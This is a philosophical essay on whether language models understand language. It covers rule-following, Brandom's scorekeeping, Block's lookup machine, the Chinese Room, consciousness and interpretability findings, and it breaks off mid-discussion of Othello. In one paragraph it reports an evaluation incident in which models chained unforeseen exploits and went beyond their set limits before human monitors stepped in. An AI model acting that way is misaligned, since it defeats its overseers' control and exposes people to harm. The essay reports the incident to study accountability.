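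Kripke imagines a sceptic who asks what makes it true that a woman has always meant addition by "plus". Suppose she has never added a number as large as 57. As PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning* explains, all her past answers then also fit another function, which Kripke calls *quus*: x quus y equals x plus y when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If asked for 68 plus 57, she will say 125. But if she meant quus in the past, she should say 5 to be consistent with what she meant then.

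She might answer that she was always disposed to say 125. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for her to add in a lifetime, and that they include dispositions to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. His more important objection is that a disposition concerns what she would say, whereas the sceptic asked what she ought to say, given what she meant. The sceptic concludes that no fact about her determines what she meant, and that this is true of everyone else and every other word.

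The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes the solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein, which is to stop looking for a fact about the individual and ask instead when people may say that someone means something. Members of a speech community may say that the woman means addition, or that she means green by "green", if her answers agree with theirs in enough cases. The pupil who writes 1004 fails this test, so the community does not count him as having grasped "+2".

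A community helps less than it seems to, because all its members together have also done only a finite number of sums. If one person's past answers fit both plus and some variant of quus, so do everyone's combined. Kripke can reply that he was only describing when people attribute meanings to one another, not claiming that agreement makes 125 the right answer. But then he has shown only that a person on her own would have nobody to attribute meanings to her, not that she could not mean anything.

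### A speaker who has always been alone

Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argued in *Scepticism, Rules and Language* (1984) that Kripke misreads Wittgenstein by taking seriously a paradox that Wittgenstein rejects. In section 201, Wittgenstein says that any action can be made to agree with a rule on some interpretation, but he immediately calls this a misunderstanding and adds that there is a way of grasping a rule "which is not an interpretation".

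Baker and Hacker conclude that a rule is not separate from its applications, so no community is needed to connect them. Writing 1002 after 1000 is part of adding 2, and anyone who doesn't know this does not yet know which rule "+2" expresses. They agree that following a rule requires a practice, but they take a practice to be a regular way of acting that other people could learn, whether or not anyone does.

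The text partly supports each side. Wittgenstein describes obeying a rule and playing chess as customs and institutions, and he says that communication in language requires agreement in judgments. These remarks favour Kripke. However, in section 199 he asks whether only one person could obey a rule, and only once in his life. He answers that rule-following could not happen only once, but he does not rule out that only one person could do it. In section 243 he imagines people who speak only in monologue, and says that an explorer might translate what they say.

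Suppose a woman has lived alone on an island since before she could talk. She has made up words for the roots she digs, and says "gam" over the ones she can eat and "tuk" over the ones that make her ill. One evening she says "gam" over a root, notices that its stem is purple, says "tuk" and throws the root away.

Wittgenstein distinguishes thinking one is obeying a rule from obeying it. He argues that someone who kept a diary of a private sensation, writing "S" each time it came, could not make this distinction, since whatever seemed right to him would be right. The woman on the island can make it, because she can look at the stem again, and if she gets it wrong she will be sick by morning. An explorer who landed the next day could learn both words from her. On Baker and Hacker's view, she follows a rule and understands what she says.

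Kripke need not disagree. He discusses Robinson Crusoe, and says that if we think of Crusoe as following rules, we are taking him into our community and applying our own tests to him. He denies that we can call someone a rule-follower if we consider him in isolation. But the woman was sorting her roots and correcting herself before anyone thought of her. It seems better to say that we would be right to take her into our community because of what she already does. Perhaps no child could survive and invent words in such conditions, but that is a question about human development, which the rule-following argument did not address.

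The argument therefore does not fully support a practice-based criterion. It gives good reason to think that understanding a word involves using it in a regular way, and that the speaker's later behavior must reflect a difference between right and wrong uses. It does not show that the speaker must belong to a community. A language model uses words in a regular way, mostly as we do, and sometimes corrects itself. Anyone who denies that it understands those words needs a more demanding account of what speakers do.

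### Brandom's parrot and the game of giving reasons

Robert Brandom, another American philosopher, gives such an account in *Making It Explicit* (1994). He imagines a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red" when it sees something red, and that picks out red things as reliably as a person would. He points out that iron also responds reliably to its surroundings, rusting in wet places and not in dry ones, but nobody thinks iron has a concept of wetness.

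The parrot's problem is that it can't infer anything from what it squawks. Someone who says that a tomato is red can conclude that it has a colour and isn't green, and can give its redness as a reason for thinking it ripe. For Brandom, a person grasps the concept of red by being able to make inferences like these, even if she can't state them as rules.

These inferences belong to what he calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. Suppose our carpenter tells a customer, "These boards are dry." She has taken on a *commitment*. She must also accept that the boards won't shrink much once fitted, and she cannot go on to say that they were part of a living tree last week. If the customer asks how she knows, she owes him an answer. She might say she tested them with a moisture meter, which would normally give her an *entitlement* to the claim. He can then repeat the claim to his wife and,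 if she doubts it, refer her to the carpenter.

But the customer may know that the meter is broken. He will then regard the carpenter as committed to the claim but not entitled to it, and he won't accept it himself. Brandom calls this *scorekeeping*. Each speaker keeps track of what the others have committed themselves to, what follows from it and whether they are entitled to it, and each remark changes the score. The carpenter keeps score on the customer too, and their scores may differ. On this account, understanding a claim means being able to commit to it, be entitled to it and keep track of where others stand on it.

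Unlike the parrot, a current assistant that reads that a tomato is red can say that the tomato is coloured, isn't green and may be ripe. Given a transcript of the argument about the boards, it can list what each person claimed, find two claims that conflict and point out that the carpenter's evidence depends on a faulty meter. If grasping a concept means being able to make the right inferences with it, language models do much of what Brandom asks for.

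A model may still lack the standing of someone who owes reasons and can demand them. Brandom's account therefore combines an ability to follow and keep track of claims with a position among other speakers. Adults usually have both, but the parrot has neither, so we cannot tell from its example which of the two it would need to understand.

### Fenoglio's argument from asymmetry

Fenoglio uses this position to argue that language models lack normative standing and so do not understand. His argument can be put in five steps.

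1. Whether someone understands is a matter of status within a shared practice, which no fact about an isolated system can settle.
2. To have this status, a speaker must be open to challenge and sanction, and must bear the consequences when others stop accepting her claims.
3. In exchanges between people and language models, only the people are in this position.
4. More capable models produce more persuasive answers, but their position stays the same.
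5. So language models do not understand, whatever they can do.

He supports the third step with three conditions that he thinks hold in every such exchange. Only people judge the outputs, by standards that come from human practices, and only people answer for the consequences. An output also has standing only if people take it up, so an output nobody reads has none, and one that someone reads and rejects has the standing of a rejected claim. He calls this arrangement *asymmetric communication*.

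Fenoglio draws on Kripke for the first step but uses only the sceptical half of his argument. In the other half, a community accepts that a speaker means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with its own. A model that does sums as we do could pass that test. Fenoglio would have to add that agreement isn't enough without accountability, a claim he gets from Brandom, not from the quus problem. If the woman on the island understands her own words, she is also a counterexample to this step, because she has no status in anyone's practice.

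Two of the three conditions do little to separate models from people. Models often correct users, and the users often agree. Fenoglio can reply that such a correction counts only because a person accepts it. But a classmate who points out a slip in someone's homework cannot enforce the correction either, and he may still understand the homework. People's words need uptake too. A letter lost in the post doesn't change what the writer's friends expect of her, yet she understood every word of it.

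Accountability does separate them, at least today. Fenoglio applies it to a security incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During an evaluation, models pursuing a narrow goal chained exploits that nobody foresaw and went beyond the limits set for them before human monitors stepped in. He grants that people can lose control of a system that acts faster than they can follow. But people chose the goal, the permissions and the limits, and people answered for the breach.

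It is much less clear that anyone who lacks accountability also lacks understanding. In Roman law, someone wronged by a slave generally had to sue the slave's owner. Yet many enslaved people worked as secretaries, teachers and doctors, and they plainly understood what they read and wrote. Fenoglio could answer that he does not mean legal standing, since owners questioned and punished the people they enslaved, who also held one another to their word. This is a good answer, but people demanded explanations from a secretary rather than his pen because he could understand the question and reply to it.

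In that case, understanding comes before accountability. People usually decide whether to hold someone responsible partly by asking what she understands. We expect more of a child as she comes to understand more, and we stop holding an old man to what he says if his dementia gets worse. Fenoglio reverses this order by claiming that being answerable makes understanding possible. He needs to give a reason for this, since these examples seem to show that people become answerable because they understand.

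### What could count as evidence of standing

Fenoglio deliberately refuses to accept any behaviour as evidence of normative standing, even models' reports on their own processing, which he regards as the most direct challenge to his view. An obvious objection is that if nothing a system does could meet his criterion, the criterion only describes how we treat the system.

The objection needs some care, because behaviour isn't the only kind of evidence. Fenoglio could find out whether a model has standing by looking at who may challenge whom and what happens afterwards, as one would to find out whether someone is a member of parliament. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the position he describes, but rules out that a model could reach it by its own abilities.

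Suppose a parliament passes a law that makes an assistant answerable for what it says, gives it a fund from which it must pay damages, and lets it sue people who mislead it. The law comes into force at midnight, and nobody changes the model. If legal standing were all that was missing, the assistant would begin to understand contracts at midnight, which is absurd. Fenoglio can say that the law would not be enough, because the system must also be able to treat a fine as a reason to speak more carefully. But that is an ability, and behaviour would be relevant evidence of whether the system has it. If he says instead that the fine must matter to the system, he is close to Haugeland's requirement that it must care.

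So the objection is largely right. As long as standing depends only on what people confer, it reflects how they have chosen to deal with a system and is a poor guide to what the system understands. It still matters for deciding whom to blame, and it may be all that Fenoglio needs for his conclusions about regulation.

Fenoglio might reply that this begs the question, because he thinks it is a category mistake to treat understanding as something in the system. He relies on Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word lies in its use. But people now commonly say that an assistant understood them, which Fenoglio calls projection. Wittgenstein's view was subtler. He wrote that we say only of human beings, and of what is like them, that they think, and he noted that we also say it of dolls. If an assistant is like a doll, then saying that it understands is a kind of play. If it is more like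 a person, the use may be a natural extension of the word. Anyone who appeals to use therefore has to examine how closely the assistant resembles a person, including in what it can do.

### Lyre's view that participation comes in degrees

Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, starts from much the same ideas in Wittgenstein but concludes nearly the opposite, that language models already understand, in an elementary sense, the language they produce. He distinguishes three kinds of *semantic grounding*, or what gives a system's words their meaning, all of which come in degrees.

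*Functional grounding* depends on an item's role in a system. A bishop in chess is whatever moves and captures along diagonals, so MuZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, has functional grounding in the game. *Causal grounding* is contact with the things that words refer to, which models have only indirectly, through text written by people who have seen those things. *Social grounding* depends on taking part in language-games, Wittgenstein's term for the activities in which words have their use, such as giving orders or telling jokes. Lyre accepts that, for Wittgenstein, MuZero would not really play chess, because playing a game is a public practice.

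He holds that models take part in our language-games exactly to the extent that we include them. Their social grounding grows as they become more useful and established as partners in conversation. In 2024 he called this grounding weak and comparable to that of young children. He thinks training on human ratings contributes to it. Fenoglio accepts that the ratings pass some human judgments on to the model, but denies that this makes the model one of the judges.

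Usefulness is not a good measure of participation. Drivers rely on satellite navigation every day and plan their journeys around it, but this doesn't make it a participant in the social practice of driving. Lyre can say that he means communicative partners, not just useful devices, but he then has to explain what makes something a partner, and the number of people who use it will not be enough.

His comparison with children is more helpful. If a four-year-old breaks a neighbour's window, her parents pay for it but make her apologise. By fifteen, she may have to pay for such damage herself. Accountability comes in degrees, as taking part in conversation does, and nobody could name the day she acquired it. Fenoglio treats normative standing as something a model simply lacks. If people acquire it gradually, he should at least consider whether a model could have a little of it.

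However, the child's parents give her more responsibility because she has become able to handle it, and Lyre's account mentions only our side of this process. Suppose a company withdraws a popular model from use and stores it unchanged. Nobody includes it in conversations any more, so its social grounding should have fallen, though it could answer every question as well as before. Lyre's social grounding has the same weakness as Fenoglio's standing, since both can change while the system stays the same. This weakness does less harm to Lyre's view, because the stored model keeps its functional and causal grounding, so he can say that it still understands.

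### The airline that answered for its chatbot

On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot told him he could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days of the date his ticket was issued. Its reply linked to another page of the website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied for the reduction and did not get it. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told him the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

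Christopher Rivers, a member of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including the chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

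The case is a clear example of how a practice can deal with a machine's false statement, though it set no great precedent. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary on the decision, describes it as an incremental development of law that already made people liable for their pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), writing to a mailing list on the law of obligations, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

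In Brandom's terms, Rivers was keeping score. He treated the chatbot's words as a claim that someone had to answer for, and he assigned the commitment to Air Canada. He also found that the airline had not taken enough care to justify the claim. This fits Fenoglio's account very well. The words had consequences because Moffatt believed them, and the chatbot bore none of them.

The chatbot may well not have understood what it told Moffatt, but the decision does not support that conclusion. Rivers said that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page, so his reasoning would also apply to a chatbot that understood bereavement fares perfectly. The airline never explained how the chatbot worked, and the decision does not show that it was a language model.

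Moffatt also telephoned the airline, and an employee told him that each flight would cost about $380 at the reduced rate. If that employee had made the false promise about claiming within 90 days, the airline would ordinarily have had to answer for that too, but nobody would conclude that the employee didn't understand English. Air Canada itself can be held fully to account, since people can challenge its claims, take it to a tribunal and make it pay. If the company understands its own fares, it presumably does so through its staff, not because it can be sued.

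Fenoglio could point out that people still treat the employee and the chatbot differently. A manager could have asked the employee for an explanation and expected her to be sorry, whereas the airline only planned to update the chatbot. But the manager would reproach only the employee because he believes that only she would understand the reproach, and he could be wrong about the chatbot.

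## The case for internal states

To find out whether a chatbot would understand a reproach, it seems natural to ask how it produces its answers. If it only retrieves an apology that someone stored, the apology is no sign of understanding, however well it fits. The American philosopher Ned Block based an argument on this idea.

### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) starts from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible or prejudiced, so Block drops them and considers a better definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, so his argument applies to understanding too.

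Block then imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and in which at least one party always makes sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what his Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the person answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

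1. The machine can reply sensibly to anything that anyone types.
2. All it does is find a stored string and copy out the next sentence.
3. Nothing that does only this understands what it types.
4. So a system can have the whole capacity for sensible conversation and understand nothing.
5. So whether a system understands depends partly on how it produces its replies.

Block argues that even if every machine owes its intelligence to its programmers, one that could learn and solve problems would have intelligence of its own, just as children do when they owe theirs to their parents' efforts. But when his own machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers has already thought of it. He adds in a footnote that the machine would be no more intelligent if its tape had arisen by cosmic accident, so it lacks intelligence because of how little it does with the tape.

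He also denies that he is giving "intelligence" a new meaning, since people already accept that a brilliant performance can mislead them. In his example, a man called Jones plays two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, until we learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The machine could not discuss this morning's news, but neither could a castaway who had been away for twenty-five years, and Block thinks the programmers could imitate such a person. He also extends the example to a robot with a stored response to every possible sequence of camera pictures, so asking the machine what is in front of it would not help.

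### Why no language model is such a table

Block estimated that his machine would need about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He thought this didn't matter because he was attacking a definition, which an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute. But no real language model could store that many strings, which is a reason to doubt that real models work like his machine.

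Suppose that a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000 possibilities for the first token in a string, 50,000 for the next and so on, so the number of strings of 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁷⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁷⁰.

Most strings of 100 tokens are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible strings, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A model with a trillion (10¹²) weights has far too few to store a reply to each. Its training text couldn't have supplied the replies either. Ten trillion tokens of text have about 10¹³ places where a string of 100 tokens could begin, so the text contains at most one in 10⁸⁷ of the sensible strings.

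Millière and Buckner accept that models memorise some passages word for word, but they cite evidence that models also write text that was not in the training data and can memorise only a limited amount.

The arithmetic shows that a model has to compute most of its replies, but not that the computation amounts to understanding. Block suggested that a machine could save memory by combining some stored conversations with a bag of tricks. He had in mind ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and answering with a stock question. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe a sceptical view that language models work in much the same way, using statistics about short sequences of words instead of the tricks. Whether that view is true depends on what happens inside the models.

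### The machine joins a village

The last step of Block's argument does not quite follow from the one before. A person and the machine may have the same capacity for conversation, but they differ both in how they produce their replies and in whether they belong to a community. A practice-based theorist can therefore agree that the machine understands nothing, and say this is because it has no place in any practice.

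We can test her explanation by imagining that the machine has such a place. A village employs it as a clerk, and its tape is long enough for fifty years of conversation. The villagers ask it for reasons, hold it to its promises and fine it when its advice is careless. Each reply depends on the whole conversation so far, so a promise it made on Monday affects what it types on Friday. After a fine, it apologises and gives more cautious advice, because the programmers stored what a chastened person would say. It also complains when the villagers break a promise to it, and they make amends.

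If the practice-based theorist says that the machine now understands, she must also say that it began to understand when the village accepted it, even though it went on copying out sentences exactly as before. This is as hard to believe as the claim that the assistant began to understand contracts at midnight.

She might say that the villagers aren't really holding the machine to its word, because that would require the machine to take a fine as a reason to be careful. But the machine does everything that someone who took a fine as a reason would do. If she still denies that it takes the fine as a reason, she must be relying on what happens inside it between the fine and the apology.

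Her best answer is that a place in a practice is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, which is all the practice-based criterion requires. She then has to say what else is needed. The machine already behaves the right way, and others treat it the right way. If the programmers compiled its tape from records of the village's own conversations, the practice formed it too. It is hard to see what could be missing except the right inner processes.

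She could add that the villagers would stop treating the machine as one of them if they opened it and found the tape. They probably would, but they would feel that it had never understood them, not that it had stopped understanding when they opened it.

Block's paper contains a similar story with the opposite outcome. People meet Martians, learn their languages, trade with them and enjoy their films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours, as if an engineer had made a different choice at every stage. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent. The village machine shares our life just as much as they do, yet we judge it differently. This is a problem for a practice-based theorist, who may want to say that the Martians' shared life with us outweighs their internal differences. The natural explanation for our different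 judgments is that the Martians work out what to say, even if the way they do it is foreign to us.

Block is less sure what to say if people turned out to work like his machine. In that case, he says, if "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human beings, he would have to admit that the machine was intelligent.

The village example is therefore a strong argument that good conversation and a place in a community are not enough for understanding. But the internal-state criterion implies that the right internal states would be enough without a community, and the example does not show that.

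### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argues against the claim that a computer could understand just by running the right program. He discusses a program from Yale that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. If a customer gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program can answer that he didn't eat it, although the story doesn't include this detail.

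Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. He follows the rules and hands back more symbols. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he returns answers. In time his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer following the same rules would have nothing he lacks, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

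Many computer scientists replied that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work entirely in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and since he would still not understand Chinese, he argued, neither would anything in him. He also found it absurd that a man and some "bits of paper" could jointly understand what the man alone does not. A critic of Searle in The New York Review of Books objected to this because the reply was about the larger system, not about what the paper does for the man's brain.

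Searle's answer is not decisive. A part can have a property that the whole lacks, and if someone asked the man in Chinese whether he understood Chinese, he would write down symbols meaning "Of course". Searle assumes that we should believe only what the man says in English. But he is right that his critics are assuming what they need to prove if their only reason for crediting the system with understanding is that it gives good answers. If the rules in the room were simply Block's list of conversations, neither the man nor the man together with the list would understand Chinese. Someone who defends the system therefore has to point to what the rules do between question and answer.

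Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi take this view in *Understanding without Consciousness* (2026). They agree with Searle that his room doesn't understand, because they think its rules contain no model of how meanings are related, but they hold that language models have learned one. This reading overlooks part of Searle's argument. The Yale program did contain stored information about restaurants, and he thought running a program wouldn't be enough for understanding, even if it imitated every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain.

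Searle, however, rejects the practice-based criterion. He holds that something about him makes it true that he understands English, and that he lacks the corresponding thing for Chinese. He attributes this understanding to the causal powers of his brain. He allows that Martians with a different chemistry might have the same powers, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. So he too requires something internal, but he disagrees with most defenders of the internal-state criterion about what it is. He doesn't say which powers of the brain matter, so nobody could use his requirement to examine a language model.

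### Conscious experience

Perhaps the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese because he has no conscious experience of what the symbols mean. The physicist Roger Penrose, whom Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi quote, thinks that understanding, in the ordinary sense of the word, requires awareness. On this view, a system understands something only if it is conscious and aware of what it understands.

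Understanding can't require the feeling that one understands. Defays (2026), in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*, reports David Chalmers's distinction between being able to explain something, being able to use it appropriately and having the experience of understanding it. People can have some of these without the others. A student may leave a lecture convinced that she has understood it and then be unable to do a single exercise. A translator may choose the right word while thinking about something else.

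Defenders can reply that the translator is at least conscious, even if she isn't attending to her work. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi argue that consciousness is unnecessary too. They distinguish the structure of meaning, which a system can track without experiencing anything, from conscious access to it. They point out that once mathematicians had defined a group, the consequences were there to discover, whether or not anyone was aware of them. This shows that there can be truths nobody is conscious of, but not that something unconscious could understand them. Their example of a chatbot translating an unpublished poem is better, because the chatbot has to choose words that fit the whole poem, and it is unclear what experience would add to that ability.

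Experience adds more to understanding when the thing being understood is itself an experience. In one thought experiment, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived in a black-and-white room. Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi say that when she first sees red, she gains a new kind of access to something she already understood, but no new meaning. That is plausible for understanding how paint absorbs light, but hard to accept for understanding what red looks like. Lin similarly separates functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from understanding based on a body and experience.

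At one point Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi claim that if something can reproduce all the behaviour that goes with a mental ability, we should not call its performance a simulation. Block's machine is a counterexample, and so is Searle's room, which they describe as simulating understanding. Their case would be stronger if it rested entirely on what goes on inside the system. They also argue that meaning has a structure like that of quantum theory, but they don't need this claim to separate understanding from experience.

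If understanding requires consciousness, current models understand only if they are conscious. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, argues that they are not. He holds that a theory of consciousness must be falsifiable and non-trivial. Language models are close to other systems that turn the same inputs into the same outputs, and he argues that no theory that meets these requirements could count those systems as conscious. Theories that link consciousness to continual learning meet his requirements, but current models do not learn continually. Someone who thinks that understanding doesn't require consciousness can accept Hoel's argument and still say that current models understand.

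Experiments may not settle the matter either. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes access consciousness, the information available to a system for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, or raw experience. Its results could count as evidence of access consciousness but "do not directly speak to" phenomenal consciousness. Asking the model is no more conclusive. When Defays asked ChatGPT in February 2026 whether it understood what it wrote, it answered no, but he notes that developers train such systems not to claim consciousness.

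Understanding may require consciousness even if nobody can check whether a system is conscious. But defenders of this requirement still need to say what experience contributes to understanding a contract or a proof. Michel (2026), in *Consciousness doesn't do that*, asks more generally which mental functions an organism could not perform without conscious states. If understanding a contract is not one of those functions, the fact that people are conscious when they read contracts is a weak reason to require consciousness for understanding them.

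### Representations that the system uses

A less demanding proposal is that a system understands something if it has representations of that thing which cause its behaviour because of what they stand for. Millière and Buckner hold that a state represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the feature. They describe a test for each condition, using subject-verb agreement.

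- **Information.** Researchers train a simple program, called a probe, to tell from the network's activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and then try it on new sentences.
- **Use.** If researchers erase this information and leave the rest alone, the network should start to make mistakes with its verbs.
- **Error.** When the network writes a plural verb after a singular subject, the probe should sometimes show that its state registered "plural". If researchers reset the state to "singular" and the network then corrects the verb, the mistake probably came from misrepresenting the subject.

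These tests do not show what makes the state wrong. Suppose flies usually trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and bees sometimes trigger it too. Unless something determines what the state is for, we could say it stands for "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. This is the old problem that an internal state cannot determine its own correct use. The usual answer is that the state's function determines what it stands for, and Millière and Buckner report a dispute about whether training can give a language model's states the right function. Training to predict the next token may give them only the function of tracking words. Mollo and Millière argue that later training on people's preferences can give them the function of tracking things in the world.

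The proposal explains what is wrong with Block's machine better than Block did. He said it lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admitted he could not say much about what that richness is. The machine's place on the tape carries information about the conversation and causes the next reply, but no single state represents the speaker's father across all the conversations that mention him. An engineer who altered one entry would change one reply, whereas if a network has a state that represents the father as dead, altering it could change what the network says about the funeral, the will and who will walk the dog.

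The main objection is that the conditions for representation are too easy to meet. The metal strip in a thermostat bends with the temperature and switches the heating on and off. Its designer gave it that function, and it can misrepresent the room's temperature if someone holds a match to it. Searle ridiculed the computer scientist John McCarthy for writing that thermostats have beliefs, arguing that a theory with this result fails to distinguish minds from other things. Someone who thinks representation is enough for understanding must either accept that the thermostat understands temperature or add further conditions.

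### A grasp of how things are connected

Beckmann and Queloz hold that understanding means appreciating how things are connected, an idea they trace to Wittgenstein and several recent theorists of knowledge. A thermostat falls short of this because it relates temperature only to a switch. Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding a language model might have. In *conceptual understanding*, one internal state responds to the same thing whether it is described in different words or languages or shown in a picture. In *state-of-the-world understanding*, the model links these states to represent facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. In *principled understanding*, it has a compact way of deriving many facts instead of memorising each one. A formula for falling objects can provide this, unlike a table of observed falls.

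A physics textbook explains very well how things are connected, but it understands nothing. Requiring a system to *grasp* the connections is close to requiring it to understand them, which would make the account circular. Beckmann and Queloz can avoid this by adding the condition on use. The connections must guide what the system does, including in cases it has not met before, and a textbook alone cannot meet that condition.

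A pocket calculator is harder to exclude because its circuits apply a compact procedure to new sums. But it cannot connect addition with counting, sharing a bill or checking a subtraction, so it understands addition very little, if at all. Understanding probably comes in degrees, depending on how many of these connections a system can make, as it does for children learning arithmetic.

Beckmann and Queloz also acknowledge that a language model may use a general principle and crude shortcuts side by side. Whether to attribute understanding to the model then depends on which of them produces the answer in a particular task, and a model that contains the right principle may still answer from a shortcut. People do this too, as when someone who understands percentages assumes that a 10% rise and a 10% fall cancel out.

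### Whether the human mind is the measure

Each of these proposals starts from what people have, so it may wrongly exclude a system that is organised differently. Block thinks he avoids this because he claims only that one kind of processing cannot produce intelligence, not that all intelligence needs the same kind. Yet in a footnote he says that some imaginary robots are unintelligent because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among ours. The same standard might exclude his Martians. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, he uses "liberalism" for the opposite mistake of ascribing mental properties to things that lack them.

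The charge of chauvinism is most serious for those who think understanding requires conscious experience, since the human case is their main reason for thinking so. Those who require a grasp of connections have a better reply, because they can compare a system with what it is meant to understand instead of with a human mind. For example, the distance an object falls depends on the square of the time, and a Martian who understood falling would have to capture this somehow, whatever its brain was like. When the subject is part of human life, such as embarrassment or promising, the connections are human ones, and it isn't chauvinism to expect a system to capture them.

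Even so, researchers can only look for what they know how to recognise. Defays warns that they may project a human-readable organisation onto models that work differently. Researchers have good evidence for a connection when they identify it inside a model and show that the model uses it. If they find nothing, the model may lack the connection or may hold it in a form that nobody has learned to read.

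## What has been found inside language models

Researchers can record every number a language model computes, change any of them and run the same sentence again, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that uses these methods to work out which computations inside a trained network produce its behaviour. Beckmann and Queloz sort its findings by their three kinds of understanding, which concern concepts, facts and principles. The best-known experiment on each kind dates from 2023 or 2024 and used a small or now outdated model, but later work has extended all three.

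### A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, the activity for each token is a list of thousands of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers think the network represents a thing or property by a direction in this space, which they call a *feature*. The further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the network represents that thing or property.

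Features are hard to find because a layer seems to hold many more of them than it has neurons. It can do this by representing features as directions that are nearly at right angles, so that activating one only slightly activates others. The overlap does little harm because few features matter at once (a text about the Eiffel Tower seldom involves quantum physics). But a single neuron may then contribute to hundreds of features, so researchers can learn little from its activity alone. They therefore train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rebuild a layer's activity from a few items in a much larger set, and then check which texts activate each item.

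In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, in pictures, and in descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF". It was most active only when the bridge was the subject. The team then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. Claude usually said it had no physical form when asked about it, but with the feature fixed at this level it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its beautiful orange colour. It also steered conversations on any subject back to the bridge.

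The feature carries information about the bridge, and changing it changes what the model writes, which is what an internal-state theorist looks for. But the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, and it may have different effects in an ordinary conversation. Their intervention also caused Claude's false answer, so that answer is poor evidence that the feature ever misrepresents anything by itself.

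Later studies have found features that respond to an even wider range of inputs. In 2025, Tarng and colleagues described one for eyes that responds to the word in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to computer code that draws eyes. Other researchers have warned that sparse autoencoders sometimes pick up statistical artefacts, which is a good reason to test what a feature does before naming it.

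A follower of Brandom can accept all this and compare the feature to his parrot, which reliably squawks "That's red" at red things. The feature is a far better detector than the parrot, but on this view a detector doesn't have a concept unless it can draw inferences. This reply is fair if the feature is isolated, but weaker if the feature leads the model to other things, such as the city the bridge is in.

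### Keeping track of a board

Beckmann and Queloz report that at least two pathways contribute when Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The words "plays" and "sport" activate features for many sports, including football. The name activates the feature for basketball and suppresses the alternatives. The model has thus connected a man with a fact about him, whereas the parrot never connects red with a fact about red.

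To find out whether a network could keep track of facts that change, Li and colleagues (2023) trained one on transcripts of the board game Othello. The network learned to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, such as E3 and D3, and was never given the board or the rules.

In Othello, one player has black discs and the other white. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. If a row reads black, white, white, empty, Black can play on the empty square and turn the whole row black. The list of moves therefore doesn't show directly who holds which square.

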